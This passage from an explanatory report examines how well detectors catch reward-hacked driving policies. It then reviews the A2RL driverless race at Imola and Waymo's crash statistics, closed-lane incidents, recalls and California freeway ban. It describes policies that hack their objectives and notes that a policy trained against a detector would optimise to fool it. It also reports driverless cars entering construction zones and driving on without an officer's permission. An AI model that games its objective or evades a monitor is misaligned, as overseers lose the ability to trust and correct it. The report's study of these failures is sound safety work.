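| Bottleneck, wrong weight | 89% | 89% | 74% | 27 |
| COVID, no political cost | 45% | 60% | 88% | 42 |

Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. The range detector was the best on the COVID task but the worst on the merge task where speed was measured in one place. A team would therefore need to know what kind of fault to expect before choosing a detector. One task had only 21 pairs, so changing the result of one comparison would move a detector's score on it by almost five percentage points.

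Pan and colleagues also report an F-1 score, which combines the share of flagged policies that are problematic with the share of problematic policies that are flagged. This score makes some detectors look better than they are. In the merge task with the wrong weight, seven of the ten policies were problematic, so a detector that flagged all ten would score 0.824, the same as all three detectors in the table.

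These detectors measure how much a policy differs from a trusted one, but a policy can differ because it is better, as a champion's driving differs from a competent club driver's. Small differences in action can also have large effects. A car that steers one degree further left than the trusted policy at every step soon leaves the track. Laidlaw and colleagues later addressed this second problem by comparing the situations that policies reach as well as the actions they choose. They used the comparison to restrain an agent during training, not to detect a hacked policy afterwards.

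A team can also add a detector to the training objective, which Pan and colleagues suggest as a way to remove unwanted behaviour. They warn that the policy would then be optimising against the detector, so the detector would have to withstand deliberate attempts to fool it. The detector would also no longer be a held-out measure, so the team would need another one to check the result.

### Five driverless cars at Imola

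Real vehicles can have faults that a simulator may not include. On 5 September 2026, the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL) held its first race outside the United Arab Emirates, at Imola in Italy. The league's mechanics give every car the same basic set-up, so teams can make their cars faster only through software, according to Sports Illustrated's *A2RL* (2026). The race therefore compares the five teams' programs fairly directly.

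The teams prepared on a digital copy of Imola in the league's simulator, then had just ten days of testing at the circuit. *A2RL's first international race brings autonomous thrills to legendary circuit* (2026) reports that they had to share the pit lane with human drivers, while they had the circuit to themselves at their usual track, Yas Marina in Abu Dhabi. Imola is also narrower, with walls closer to the track and steep changes in height. Alessandro Tucci, an A2RL executive, told Sports Illustrated that the cars' laser scanners work horizontally and had not been tested on hills.

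The reigning champion, TUM's car, returned to the pits after the formation lap with a brake problem and retired when a reset did not fix it. Late in the race, the two leading cars, Unimore's and PoliMOVE's, collided. A sensor failure had left Unimore's car effectively blind, its safety protocols stopped it quickly, and PoliMOVE's car was too close behind to swerve.

Al Zaabi (2026) reports in *UAE team Kinetiz triumphs as driverless racing series A2RL makes Imola debut* that Kinetiz won the 12-lap race by 10.963 seconds from Constructor. Both had been trailing PoliMOVE and Unimore, which still placed third and fourth in the results after a collision put them out of the race. Racing teams care most about finishing order, but here it is weak evidence of which program was fastest.

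None of these accounts attributes the collision or the brake problem to a faulty objective. But they show that a response that is safe for a lone car can be dangerous in traffic. Stopping is sensible for a blind car on an empty track, but it gives a car close behind very little time to react.

A requirement that a car must always be able to stop behind the one ahead would test for this. If both cars are travelling at speed $v$ with a gap of $d$, the distance left between them after an emergency stop is

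$$\rho = d + \frac{v^2}{2a_1} - v\tau - \frac{v^2}{2a_2}$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the braking rates of the leading and following cars, and $\tau$ is the follower's reaction time. The reports do not give these figures for Imola, so suppose both cars are doing 200 km/h. The leader brakes at 20 m/s², and the follower reacts in a tenth of a second and brakes at 17 m/s². If the follower is half a second behind, it stops with 8.6 metres to spare. At a fifth of a second, the score is −8.1 metres, so it hits the leader. A car that always kept the safer distance would find overtaking harder, and a team would have to decide whether that was worth it.

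Reports differ on how close these cars are to human pace. Before the race, Sports Illustrated reported a gap of 0.850 seconds to the league's reference drivers, Daniil Kvyat and Juju Noda, down from nine seconds two years earlier. After the race, *AI racing explained as 'robot' cars close in on F1 driver pace* (Maher, 2026) reported that the cars were a few seconds behind human drivers. The smaller figure probably comes from Yas Marina, where the teams had raced for two seasons, and the gap at a familiar circuit doesn't reliably predict the gap at a new one.

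### Waymo's crash record and its closed lanes

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has far more driving to measure than any racing team. Its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives the company's rate as 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, which is 82% lower than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas.

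Those are Waymo's own figures, but an independent study also found that its cars crashed less often than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, examined about 50 million of the company's driverless miles. It found 1.28 crashes of all kinds per million miles, compared with 4.06 for humans, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). In Austin, however, the driverless cars crashed 4% more often than humans, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026).

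On 5 November 2026, three of Waymo's driverless cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 in California. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco, and an officer had to swerve in front of it to slow it down (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways, calling the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every city that had them (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

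The crash record is compatible with the ban because the record could not have shown this behaviour. Waymo's analysis covers only city streets, as Clubic notes, and the closures were on freeways. Including freeways would not have revealed the behaviour, since the cars that entered the closed lanes did not hit anything. In Phoenix, for example, six Waymo cars drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in April 2026, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the federal road-safety agency. Yet *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) found no incidents related to freeway construction in the agency's crash data for the city. Both are accurate, because the recall report includes unwanted behaviour that did not lead to a crash.

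Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles implies about 182 such crashes over 271.3 million miles. The recall filings from July and November list 24 cases in which cars entered closed lanes or construction zones. Even if every case had caused an injury crash within those miles, the rate would have risen only to 0.76, still 80% below the human figure. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that safety dashboards of this kind can give too little weight to unusual cases and minor incidents, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

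The filings only partly explain the cars' behaviour. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco. According to NHTSA's report, the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, did not recognise the construction zone, or both. The first would be a fault in how the software weighs its goals and the second a fault in perception, but the report does not make clear how much each contributed. For the November recall, Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* (2026) reports only that cars failed to recognise closed lanes correctly, which does not point to a faulty objective.

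Waymo had already tried to fix the problem with a June software update, which was meant to improve recognition of construction zones, give them higher priority over other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. But eight cars entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo changed where its cars could operate on 6 November, and three more entered a coned-off construction area on 9 November. Waymo was still working on the remedy when it filed the new recall on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026). Federal investigators are also asking why most of Waymo's recorded failures to stop for school buses happened after an update intended to prevent them.

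A second recall filed on the same day concerned a failure that temporal logic describes well. In May, a Waymo car correctly stopped at an intersection when a police officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors. Once the road ahead cleared, the car drove on without permission and hit another vehicle. It would have passed a test that checked only whether it recognised a stop signal. It broke the rule that it must stay stopped until the officer signals it to go, and testing that rule requires a scenario in which the officer disappears from view. Waymo completed an update for this fault on 6 November.

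California's condition for lifting its freeway ban on Waymo also concerns how the cars behave rather than how often they crash. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations before the state will consider letting them back on freeways.
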